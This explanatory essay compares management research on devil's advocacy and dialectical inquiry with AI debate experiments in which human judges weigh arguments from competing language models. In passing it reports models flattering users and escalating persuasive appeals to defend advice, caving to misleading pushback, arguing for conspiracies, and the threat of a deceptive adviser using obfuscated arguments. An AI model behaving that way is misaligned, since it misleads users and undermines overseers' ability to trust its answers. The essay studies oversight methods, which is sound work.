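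Emshoff and Mitroff developed a more systematic version in 1978. Managers list the assumptions behind an existing strategy, negate them, and check whether the same data could support a different strategy. They then pool the original and opposing assumptions, rate each for importance and certainty to decide which are acceptable, and build a new strategy on those. In the pump company, the assumption that customers left over price would rate as very important but not at all certain, so it would be the obvious one to investigate.

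These field studies had no comparison groups. Mason's executives might have done just as well with a critic and no counterplan, or with another week of ordinary meetings. The management researcher Richard Cosier argued that the field evidence was inconclusive, and that managers might get the same benefits from a devil's advocate without having to specify an alternative plan.

In a 1978 laboratory experiment by Cosier and his colleagues, which Simko summarises, 108 business undergraduates ran a simulated shop that sold two products, setting prices, product mix, advertising and promotions over eight rounds. After the second round, some students received an expert's plan, some a plan with a critique, some a plan with a counterplan, and the rest no advice. Students with the critique made higher profits than those with the single plan or the counterplan in all three simulated markets, and higher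 profits than those without advice in two of the three. In a later experiment by post, planners at the charity United Way of America wrote proposals after reading similar material, and judges gave the most consistently low ratings to proposals from those who had read a plan and a counterplan.

Cosier and Schwenk suggested a reason after another experiment, in which 96 undergraduates predicted companies' price-to-earnings ratios. People who get two contradictory plans may choose one and accept all its assumptions, while people who get a plan and a critique are more likely to go back to the data and form their own assumptions.

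Mitroff objected that dialectical inquiry was meant to help interested parties learn and invent new options through "active, heated, and intense debate", not to pick the best of several given options. Simko adds that the students in the shop experiment had no structured debate, and that the charity's planners worked alone. Cosier defended controlled experiments by asking where medicine would be if it had dismissed all research that didn't involve real subjects in real settings.

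Both men had a point. Experiments on paper are a poor guide to a boardroom where the two sides know the business and have to live with the decision. But a person reading a critique of an AI's answer alone at a screen is doing much the same as Cosier's students, so the laboratory results are more relevant there. AI debate, which is related to dialectical inquiry, differs in that it includes the exchange of replies that the students lacked.

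### Better decisions and less contented groups

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of MBA students analyse a business case by dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. According to Simko, educators and researchers in management then rated the groups' recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups received higher ratings for both than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry was also better than devil's advocacy at revealing assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more eager to keep working together and more accepting of their group's decision.

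Students have little at stake in such an exercise, but experienced managers produced a similar pattern. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-advancing middle managers involved in strategic planning. Groups using either conflict technique again made significantly better decisions than the consensus groups. Their members reported re-evaluating their own assumptions and recommendations more, but accepted their groups' decisions less. This time, the researchers found no differences between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy.

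As the managers repeated their procedures, they made better decisions, re-evaluated more, reacted more favourably and took less time. Part of the discontent therefore probably came from unfamiliarity. But experience helped with all three procedures, including consensus, so comparing people's first attempts at devil's advocacy with their usual way of holding meetings may underrate the technique.

Low acceptance of a decision is a serious problem in a company, because the people who lost the argument often have to carry it out. It matters less when one person is checking an AI's answers and has no colleagues to win over, but that person could still lose confidence in answers that were right.

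Discontent may not be inevitable either. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments, one with final-year business students and one with experienced managers, who ran companies in a computer simulation called the Executive Game. Those who used dialectical inquiry put their companies in a better long-term position than those who used devil's advocacy or consensus, and were more satisfied. In Simko's own experiments with a business simulation, a modified form of dialectical inquiry performed about as well as the standard one, and participants perceived significantly less conflict. A simulation that covers several simulated years gives people time to see a plan succeed, which may make them think better of the argument that led to it.

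Whether opposition helps is much clearer than which form of it works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. The finding on assumptions is the opposite of the 1986 result.

Valacich and Schwenk also found an advantage for devil's advocacy in a laboratory experiment where groups worked on a case problem either face to face or through computers. Groups with a devil's advocate developed and considered more solutions, and chose a better one, than groups that used dialectical inquiry or received only an expert's recommendation. The computer-mediated groups considered more solutions than the face-to-face groups and were more satisfied with the process, but they needed more rounds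 of voting to agree. Both kinds of group were equally satisfied with their decisions. People may find it easier to propose an unpopular option when typing, but harder to end the discussion.

### When each member knows something different

In a *hidden profile*, each group member has a clue that nobody else has, and the group can find the best option only by combining the clues. In the pump company, the service manager might know that the lost customers had complained about slow visits, the finance manager might know that most of them now pay more elsewhere, and the personnel manager might know that the sales staff are leaving. Each clue alone is easy to explain away, but together they rule out price as the cause.

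Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested devil's advocacy in groups of this kind. Groups that used it made better decisions than groups that simply talked. The researchers know the best answer to a hidden profile in advance, so judging the decisions doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. This makes the experiment more relevant to checking AI answers than most of the management research.

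The devil's advocacy groups also had more *affective conflict*, meaning personal friction rather than disagreement about the task. Waddell and colleagues warn that this could make it harder for a group to carry out its solution, and they recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism. Based on similar experiments with advocacy procedures, they also caution that the benefit may shrink when the profile is more deeply hidden.

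A likely mechanism is that people who have to argue bring up more facts. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, groups that followed an advocacy procedure discussed more shared information, and more information that only one member had, than groups in free discussion did. But an advocate can only draw out what somebody in the room knows. If no one at the pump company has spoken to the lost customers, the questions about why they left will go unanswered, and the managers will have to decide how much that should count against the plan.

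### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Most of the planning experiments relied on ratings, because a plan for an imaginary company can't turn out to be right or wrong. Raters may reward a plan for being thorough, and a group that has answered a long list of objections will tend to write a thorough one. An average rating also can't show whether the advocate improved poor plans, worsened good ones, or did both.

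Forecasts allow a stricter test. Collins's *Improving deliberation* quotes an account of an experiment by Sniezek, who asked groups of five undergraduates to predict the next month's sales at a campus shop from 14 months of past figures. The members first made individual estimates, whose average served as the baseline. The groups then used one of four procedures. In the *dictator* procedure, they chose their best member to decide for them. In *Delphi*, they made anonymous estimates in several rounds, without meeting, until they agreed. In the *dialectic* procedure, they saw their average and thought of every reason why sales might be higher or lower. The remaining groups discussed the question until they reached consensus.

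| Procedure | Reduction in error compared with the members' average |
|---|---|
| Dictator | 7.5% |
| Delphi | 2.3% |
| Dialectic | 1.3% |
| Consensus | 0.8% |
| Best member's own estimate | 11.6% |

The dialectic groups were barely more accurate than the consensus groups. Their procedure resembled consider-the-opposite more than Mason's debate, since nobody had to defend a rival forecast. The result comes from one task with small groups of students, but it suggests that arguing over a number adds little if the members have no further information about it.

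The dictators' results are more worrying. Groups were fairly good at identifying their best member, but after the discussion the chosen members moved their estimates toward the group's average, which made their error 8.5% larger than at the start. A knowledgeable judge can become less accurate after hearing objections from less knowledgeable people, and the same could happen to an expert whose AI system raises weak objections to a sound answer.

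### Pooling the experiments

In *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989), Schwenk statistically combined the results of studies to try to settle the strategic-planning dispute, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Schwenk found that people made better decisions with devil's advocacy than with expert advice alone. Dialectical inquiry did not show this advantage on ill-structured tasks, and neither technique outperformed the other.

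These findings are consistent if dialectical inquiry falls somewhere between devil's advocacy and expert advice. The gap between devil's advocacy and expert advice could then be large enough to detect, while the two smaller gaps were not. The results therefore favor devil's advocacy as the better-supported technique, but they don't prove that dialectical inquiry is useless.

Still, the result on ill-structured tasks casts some doubt on Mason and Mitroff's advice, because they recommended dialectical inquiry for ill-structured problems. An ill-structured problem is one where people disagree about what the problem is, like the pump company's falling sales. Many questions that people put to an AI are better structured. For example, a lawyer could look up whether a buyer can enforce an oral contract, and an objection to the AI's answer is either legally sound or not.

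Thirty years later, Fjermestad's review found a similar split, with case and field studies supporting dialectical inquiry and experiments favouring devil's advocacy. Fjermestad points out that managers led the process in the field studies but not in the experiments. Another plausible reason is that Mason's two groups of executives already believed in their opposing plans, while experimenters usually had to give participants a counterplan that nobody in the room believed in.

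### Does the opponent have to mean it?

The main objection to appointed opponents comes from the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who argues that role-played opposition doesn't make people think the way authentic dissent does.

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth describes how she and her colleagues compared sincere dissent with devil's advocacy. Each participant considered a compensation case and saw arguments that seemed to come from other people but that the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two others also favoured low compensation, as she did. In one condition, the remaining person agreed. In another, that person sincerely favoured high compensation. In a third, the experimenter had asked that person to argue for high compensation as a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate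 made identical arguments.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts and noted whether each was the participant's own or a paraphrase of something she had read. People who had faced the devil's advocate seemed to think mainly of ways to strengthen their original view, and less about other possibilities.

One weakness of that design is that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to believe the assigned position, and one known to believe the opposite. They also measured the number and quality of participants' solutions, not just their thoughts. Authentic dissent worked better than all three kinds of advocate.

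The advocate who believed the assigned position is the most informative case. That person was sincere and still did less good than a dissenter without a role, so insincerity can't be the whole explanation. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Perhaps people treat any assigned speech as part of the procedure and listen politely before doing what they already planned to do.

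Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, reached a similar conclusion with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. They asked which option each person preferred, then formed groups of three in which either everyone preferred the same option or a minority disagreed with the majority. Some groups of each type used devil's advocacy and others didn't. Real disagreement was more effective than devil's advocacy at keeping groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because people who know that a colleague disagrees are less sure of themselves and more willing to read what might prove them wrong.

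This experiment measured what information people looked for, and Nemeth's experiment measured participants' thoughts and solutions. Neither shows directly that authentic dissent leads to more correct decisions. But De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite other research by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed beforehand.

### The case for contrived dissent

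Defenders of devil's advocacy can accept all of this and still recommend the technique, because a manager whose whole team agrees can quickly appoint an advocate but can't make anyone sincerely disagree. They are comparing the technique with no dissent at all, and the evidence supports them on that comparison. Devil's advocacy did better than consensus among the MBA students and the middle managers, better than free discussion in the hidden-profile groups, and better than expert advice in Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis.

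Nemeth's own account of majorities partly supports the defenders of devil's advocacy. She says in the same interview that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a single challenger frees other people to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong. A devil's advocate also breaks the unanimity, though less convincingly.

The two kinds of dissent can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing option. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. The tendency was weaker in groups that had both real disagreement at the outset and a devil's advocate. A structured role may help a real minority get a hearing, much as Mason's debate did for executives who already held opposing views.

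Authentic dissent also has drawbacks. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 78 articles on disagreement among top managers about fundamental questions of strategy, finds that its overall effect on organisations is negative. Some of that association could arise because poor performance causes dissent, since managers of a failing company have more to disagree about. A lasting split among top managers also differs from a colleague disputing one decision. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat sincere conflict as good in itself.

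A judge also has a statistical reason to pay more attention to authentic dissent. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time on two-option questions, and a second adviser, whose errors are independent of the AI's, is right 70% of the time. They will disagree on 40% of the questions (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70). The AI is right 87.5% of the time when they agree, but only 56% of the time when they disagree, so the judge learns something from the adviser's disagreement even before reading the argument. An advocate told to attack every answer objects to all of them, so the AI is still right 75% of the time when the advocate objects, and the judge can learn only from the content of the objection.

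Discounting an assigned objection is therefore partly reasonable. But people go too far if they ignore a good argument, such as the one about the lost customers, because the person who made it was only playing a part.

For AI systems, this suggests that how an opponent reaches its position matters more than whether it can be sincere. If a second model answers the question without seeing the first model's answer, and objects only if its own answer differs, its objections are informative in the way authentic dissent is. A model instructed to attack whatever it sees is an appointed advocate. The independent model's advantage shrinks if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, because they will then often agree on a wrong answer.

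### A language model against the majority

An AI opponent might avoid some of the friction, since no group member has to take the unpopular side. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried this with 48 people in South Korea in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*. Their devil's advocate argued against the view of the human majority, unlike the language-model devil's advocates that attack an AI's recommendation.

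The researchers divided the participants into 12 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and had them discuss two decisions in an online chat: whom to promote and which contract partner to choose. They told the seniors that their situation called for stability, and the junior that theirs called for an ambitious choice, so that the junior would probably end up in a minority of one. The seniors also expected to decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, which gave the junior a reason to go along with them. (In the end, the researchers paid everyone the same.)

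Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. After about every eight messages, OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the emerging majority view and posted a counterargument, usually as a tactful question. Another component checked the counterarguments for repetition. Participants were significantly more satisfied with the process and the outcome when the AI took part, and the juniors' ratings improved most. Juniors also reported more *psychological safety*, the sense that one can speak up without being punished, while the seniors' ratings hardly changed. The discussions took slightly more mental effort with the AI, but the increase was not significant.

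A larger experiment, *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, had 96 participants in 24 groups with the same division into seniors and juniors. It added a version in which the junior could send the AI a private message, which the AI reworded and posted as its own. The AI also kept producing its own counterarguments so that the seniors couldn't tell which objections came from the junior.

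The AI's own counterarguments again made the atmosphere more flexible and the participants more satisfied. The private channel led juniors to contribute more, as its designers hoped, but the juniors also felt less safe and less satisfied, even though the channel was meant to protect them. An example in the paper may help explain why. A junior writes that one candidate would suit a government-run company better than a private one. The AI rewrites this as a comment that steady candidates often seem a safe choice, but that the best fit can depend on the company and the role. This removes almost all of the specific objection. A junior who saw this happen, and then saw the seniors pass over the AI's version, might well feel worse than if they had said nothing.

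Neither experiment was designed to measure whether the groups decided correctly. In the 2025 experiment, each task offered a stable option, an ambitious one and a compromise, with no right answer, and participants rated the quality of the outcome. Their satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy. In Schweiger and colleagues' study of managers, members of the groups that made better decisions accepted those decisions less. An AI that raises its objections as tactful questions may please group members partly because they can easily ignore it.

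## Having AI systems argue both sides

For a judge working alone, it matters more that an AI opponent finds any flaw in an answer than that it is tactful. Our non-expert judge can't think of the exception for buyers who have already moved in, and a lawyer who knows about the exception can't read every answer the AI produces. A second AI system may know as much law as the first, and it can write an objection to every answer in seconds.

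People also seem reluctant to argue with an AI themselves. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view, but some participants thought they were talking to another person and others to a chatbot. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and were more easily persuaded. Many people in the pilot studies assumed that an AI's position is fixed, which would leave little point in disputing it.

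A human expert might still lose the argument to an AI system. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the humans included professional canvassers and world championship debaters, some with £1,000 bonuses at stake. The AI systems seem to have won by producing more information faster, since coached experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

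An AI can also use this advantage to argue for a falsehood. In the experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. An obvious remedy is to give the AI an opponent with the same knowledge, speed and fluency, so that neither side can win on those alone.

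### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a game:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that said the most useful true things.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss.

Debate was proposed as a way to train AI. Copies of a model would debate each other many times and learn to give answers that hold up against counterarguments. After that, a user could ask for an answer without needing a debate. Most experiments with human judges instead use debate to help the judge decide a single question, and don't use the verdict to train the model.

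"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument and ignores everything else, including the beaches and temperatures, so it stays short enough for a person to judge. A system that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, because it has conceded that its first answer was wrong.

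Having AI systems argue both sides depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question, but one of their mathematical examples shows why it might be true. Suppose a system claims that there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them. The opponent asks for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to 170, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent points to it. The first system then has to split that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, the two systems disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

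To generalise this, let H be a judge who can carry out any reasonably quick check and then answers true or false, q the question, x an adviser's argument and y a critic's reply:

- Judge alone: H(q)
- One adviser: there is an x for which H(q, x) is true
- Adviser and critic: there is an x for which H(q, x, y) is true whatever y is

A judge with one adviser accepts if any argument passes the check. Adding a critic means the argument must also hold up against the best available reply. Each further reply lets the same judge settle harder questions. If the number of replies can grow with the length of the question, perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve it.

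The prime number example is easy for the honest player because a false total means the count for at least one half is false, and a capable opponent can work out which. Arguments about law or medicine may not divide so neatly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes *obfuscated arguments*, in which the opponent can only guess which step is false. The judge then hears a detailed case from one side, while the other can only insist that it contains a mistake somewhere. An earlier theoretical paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), warns that in some debates a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer.

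Irving and colleagues' experiment couldn't fully test the premise. Two systems argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, each revealing pixels to a simple image classifier that acted as the judge. When the classifier saw six pixels, the competition raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the dishonest system could only choose which pixels to reveal, not fake them, whereas an AI arguing about contract law can also misstate the rule.

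### One adviser, two advisers or a debate

Three procedures give the judge progressively more opposition. Suppose the question is again whether the buyer can enforce the oral sale of the house.

In *consultancy*, the judge reads an AI's argument for one answer. The judge can usually question the AI before deciding.

In *double consultancy*, the judge also reads a separate argument for "yes", based on the payment and the new kitchen. Neither AI sees the other's argument, so the judge has to work out how the two bear on each other.

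In a debate, the two AIs find some of the counterarguments for the judge. The one arguing for "no" might reply that the payment could have been rent. The other might point out that tenants rarely rebuild kitchens at their own expense. The judge sees which claims the other side can answer.

Each procedure resembles one that management researchers tested on groups, but none is an exact match:

| AI procedure | Closest group procedure | Where the likeness fails |
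|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Expert advice | The judge can question the adviser, and researchers may have told it to argue for a wrong answer |
| Double consultancy | Dialectical inquiry on paper | The judge has to pick one of the answers and can't combine them |
| Debate | Dialectical inquiry with a live debate | The judge watches the argument instead of taking part |
| Debate with a critic who offers no rival answer | Devil's advocacy | In some versions the critic may agree with the answer |

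The missing synthesis matters most for plans. Mason's executives used their debate to discover assumptions and then wrote a third plan, but a question such as whether a sale is enforceable has only two possible answers. Cosier and Schwenk's worry that people will pick one of two plans and accept all of it is therefore more serious when the AI systems are debating plans.

AI debates also have the weakness that Nemeth found in devil's advocates, since at least one side usually argues for an assigned position. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids this by letting the critic decide whether to agree with the proposed answer.

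### Why the same system can't oppose itself by defending its answer

It would be simpler to challenge the AI that gave the answer and see how well it responds. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a Harvard working paper by Randazzo and colleagues, examined what happens when professionals do this. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers gave 72 Boston Consulting Group employees access to GPT-4 and asked them to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

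When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. When they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised greater effort and transparency, but kept the same conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider range of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that so much unrequested analysis could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

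Downes objects that the study used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and that the task may have had no correct answer. A business student might also defend a recommendation against a sceptical professor, and a good recommendation deserves a defence. These objections are fair, because logs of a model defending its advice can't show that the advice was bad, and newer models may respond differently.

Other research has found models with the opposite fault. A*STAR's *AI’s peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) reports that even cutting-edge models can give in to a user's persistent misleading arguments, and University of Arizona News' *Study* describes a similar result from an assessment of seven models. A user who challenges such a model directly may still learn little, because its reply may depend mainly on how hard the user pushes. Whether the model defends its answer or backs down is informative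 only if it defends right answers more firmly than wrong ones.

Randazzo's team recommends separate "judge agents" whose task is to criticise other AI outputs. A judge agent can be the same model as the one it criticises. In both of the large human experiments described below, the two debaters were copies of one model. The important change is that one copy is assigned to find faults in the answer, whereas an AI defending its own advice has no such task.

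### The first experiments with human judges

Researchers began with reading comprehension, using QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, while the judges saw only part of it or none. This gave the debaters an artificial advantage in knowledge. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out, hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning ability intact, so it imitates only part of the gap between a person and a much more capable AI.

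In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one and two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, allowed a freer exchange in which debaters quoted the passage and judges asked questions, and their judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that many errors in those consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same passage can quote what the other side leaves out.

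Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, judges who heard from only a single consultant agreed more often when the consultant was more persuasive, and became less accurate. This is some of the best evidence for the premise of debate, because it suggests that persuasive skill helps judges find the truth when both sides have it.

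Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate by having them play against copies of themselves, which improved judges' accuracy. They also introduced double consultancy, in which the judge sees a case for each answer but no replies, and found it the strongest of their baselines. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come just from seeing both cases.

Elasky and colleagues note another limit of these early results. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, so some of that advantage came from debaters finding the right quotation. Finding quotations is still useful to someone with a long contract and little time, but it helps less when the judge already has all the facts and the difficulty lies in the reasoning.

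### COVID-19 claims and judges with firm beliefs

Another drawback of passages from stories is that few judges hold opinions about them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong views. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. From a pool of 650 people, they selected 34 judges with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics.

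Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. In debate sessions, one copy of GPT-4o then argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. They argued over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either. In consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for a side the researchers picked at random and answered the judge's questions. Afterwards the judge answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments before and after.

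| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points, while consultancy harmed the mainstream judges and helped the sceptics somewhat. Among sceptics, debate's lead of 4.7 points over consultancy was not statistically significant.

Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. For sceptics, the way answers changed did not differ significantly between the two formats. Debate therefore protected correct beliefs mainly among mainstream judges, whom a single adviser could mislead most easily.

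The judges' initial confidence also mattered. Among correct answers first given with low confidence, 11.8% became wrong after a debate and 40.7% after a consultancy. Among those given with high confidence, the figures were 13.1% and 26.7%. The evidence that debate corrects more mistakes than consultancy is much weaker. Debate corrected 61.5% of low-confidence errors and consultancy 53.6%. For high-confidence errors, the figures were 33.3% and 41.9%. Neither difference was significant.

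Judges' confidence was more realistic after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. It was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Stating 50% confidence on every question, which gives no information about which answers are right, would have scored 0.25, better than the judges did after consultancy.

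All 896 sessions came from 68 people, most of whom judged many claims. Sessions from one person tend to resemble each other, and a judge who had seen several debates might have learned to distrust a lone consultant. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger than an estimate that treats the sessions as independent.

### Unfamiliar science and one debate per person

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by showing each person only one debate or consultancy. They ran five human experiments with 507 participants in total. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life and supersonic airliners. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Debate helped people correct their judgments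 but gave most of the model judges no comparable benefit.

For example, a participant who believed that supersonic aircraft never existed had to choose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The incorrect statement was that the government was supporting exploratory research, and the correct one was that it was restricting an existing market. They chose, read three short turns from each of two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

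Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a significant improvement (p = .028). After a consultancy, it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, although participants became more confident. The consultant argued for the wrong statement half the time, so a participant who always believed the consultant would have scored 50%.

The debate group started 10 points lower, which makes the contrast less clear. On a two-option question, people who know nothing and guess again will drift back toward 50%, so part of the 16-point gain may be due to an unlucky start. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and a final difference of 9 points between groups of that size could easily be chance. Two further groups read debates before discussing them with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither gain was significant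 after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across all three groups was about 10 points, which is a better estimate than 16.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate on one statement helped another group answer a different question on the same topic, such as whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or a test flight. The group scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The higher score is encouraging but not significantly better than guessing.

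Discussing a debate with one another after reading it does not seem to make people more accurate. In groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When people instead discussed the debate with two language models that argued for opposite statements, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%. Neither change was significant.

The results looked better when Carro and colleagues recalculated the individual answers from the debate and deliberation experiments as group votes. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant.

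Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If three judges are each right with probability r and make independent errors, the majority is right with probability

r³ + 3r²(1 − r)

For r = 0.6 this is about 0.65, and for r = 0.45 it is about 0.43. Voting amplifies individual judges' advantage or disadvantage, so a debate that moves them from below 50% to above it produces an even larger gain in the vote. But if a misleading argument convinces most of the judges who read it, a majority will endorse the mistake more often than one judge would. The judges' errors may also not be independent, since they all read AI arguments and may find the same ones convincing.

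Confidence predicted accuracy here, as it did after Rahman's debates. Among participants who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74.0% were right, compared with 61.3% of all participants. An organisation could accept the confident judgments and send the others to an expert. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75.0%, and just 27.6% of the judgments met it.

The topics and the format limit what the results imply for harder tasks. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them, and the questions required knowledge rather than long chains of reasoning. Three turns of a hundred words would also have left little room for an obfuscated argument to develop.

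### Is a consultant who is wrong half the time a fair comparison?

Most of these studies judge debate by how much better it does than consultancy, in which the AI argues for a wrong answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues observe that ordinary chatbot use is structured like consultancy, since one model argues for an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. But people mostly consult systems that are right much more than half the time and that choose their own answers. Elasky and colleagues argue that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy "artificially weak".

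Rahman and colleagues' results can be divided up to see how much this matters. The table shows how often judges finished with the right answer after a consultancy:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for the right answer | Consultant argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 49% |
| Wrong | 75% | 19% |
| All sessions | 84% | 37% |

Judges thus accepted 84% of the consultant's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, almost the same rates as Recchia and colleagues' participants. In both experiments, people followed a single AI most of the time and were only slightly able to tell when it was wrong.

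If the AI is right with probability p, and judges go on accepting its right and wrong answers at these rates, their accuracy with one consultant is

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, this gives the 60% accuracy that Rahman and colleagues observed. At p = 0.75, it gives 72%, slightly better than the 70% their judges achieved with debate. The two procedures are equally accurate when the AI is right about 70% of the time. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a judge who copied its answers would be more accurate than one using either procedure.

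The difference in harmful reversals shrinks too. By the same figures, 46 of the mainstream judges' 52 harmful reversals under consultancy came in sessions where the consultant was instructed to argue for the wrong answer. If the consultant were wrong only a quarter of the time, the rate would fall from 22.9% to about 14%. That is still well above the 8.6% for debate, so debate's protective effect doesn't depend entirely on comparing it with a consultant that is wrong so often.

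These projections assume that people would treat an AI's own answer as they treated an assigned one. They might well trust the AI's own answer more if they knew its record. A model may also argue more convincingly for its own mistake than for a claim it could recognize as false. If so, 37% is too optimistic for judges facing a real error.

Researchers had good reasons for splitting right and wrong answers evenly. Recchia and colleagues point out that an even split gives an experiment as much power to detect effects on wrong answers as on right ones, and that a judge can't do well just by deferring. It also suits the fear behind scalable oversight, which is that an AI that deliberately deceives people could be right on everything they can check and wrong where it matters, so its average record would be no protection. Assigned consultancy is a reasonable test of resistance to a deceptive adviser,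 but a poor guide to whether adding an opponent would improve the everyday use of a mostly reliable AI.

Open consultancy, where the AI picks its own answer, is the better comparison for that purpose, and it is harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues cite Roger's argument that a strong version would also train the AI to be convincing, and note that even without this training, open consultancy has been hard to outperform reliably. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their baseline on coding and logic problems, with language models as judges, and debate still beat it in three of five pairings of debater and judge.

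In those experiments, almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Neither Rahman's human experiment nor Carro's included double consultancy, so their judges may have needed only to read a case for each side. If so, the judge in the house sale could get most of the benefit from one well-informed paragraph about what happens when a buyer has already paid and moved in.

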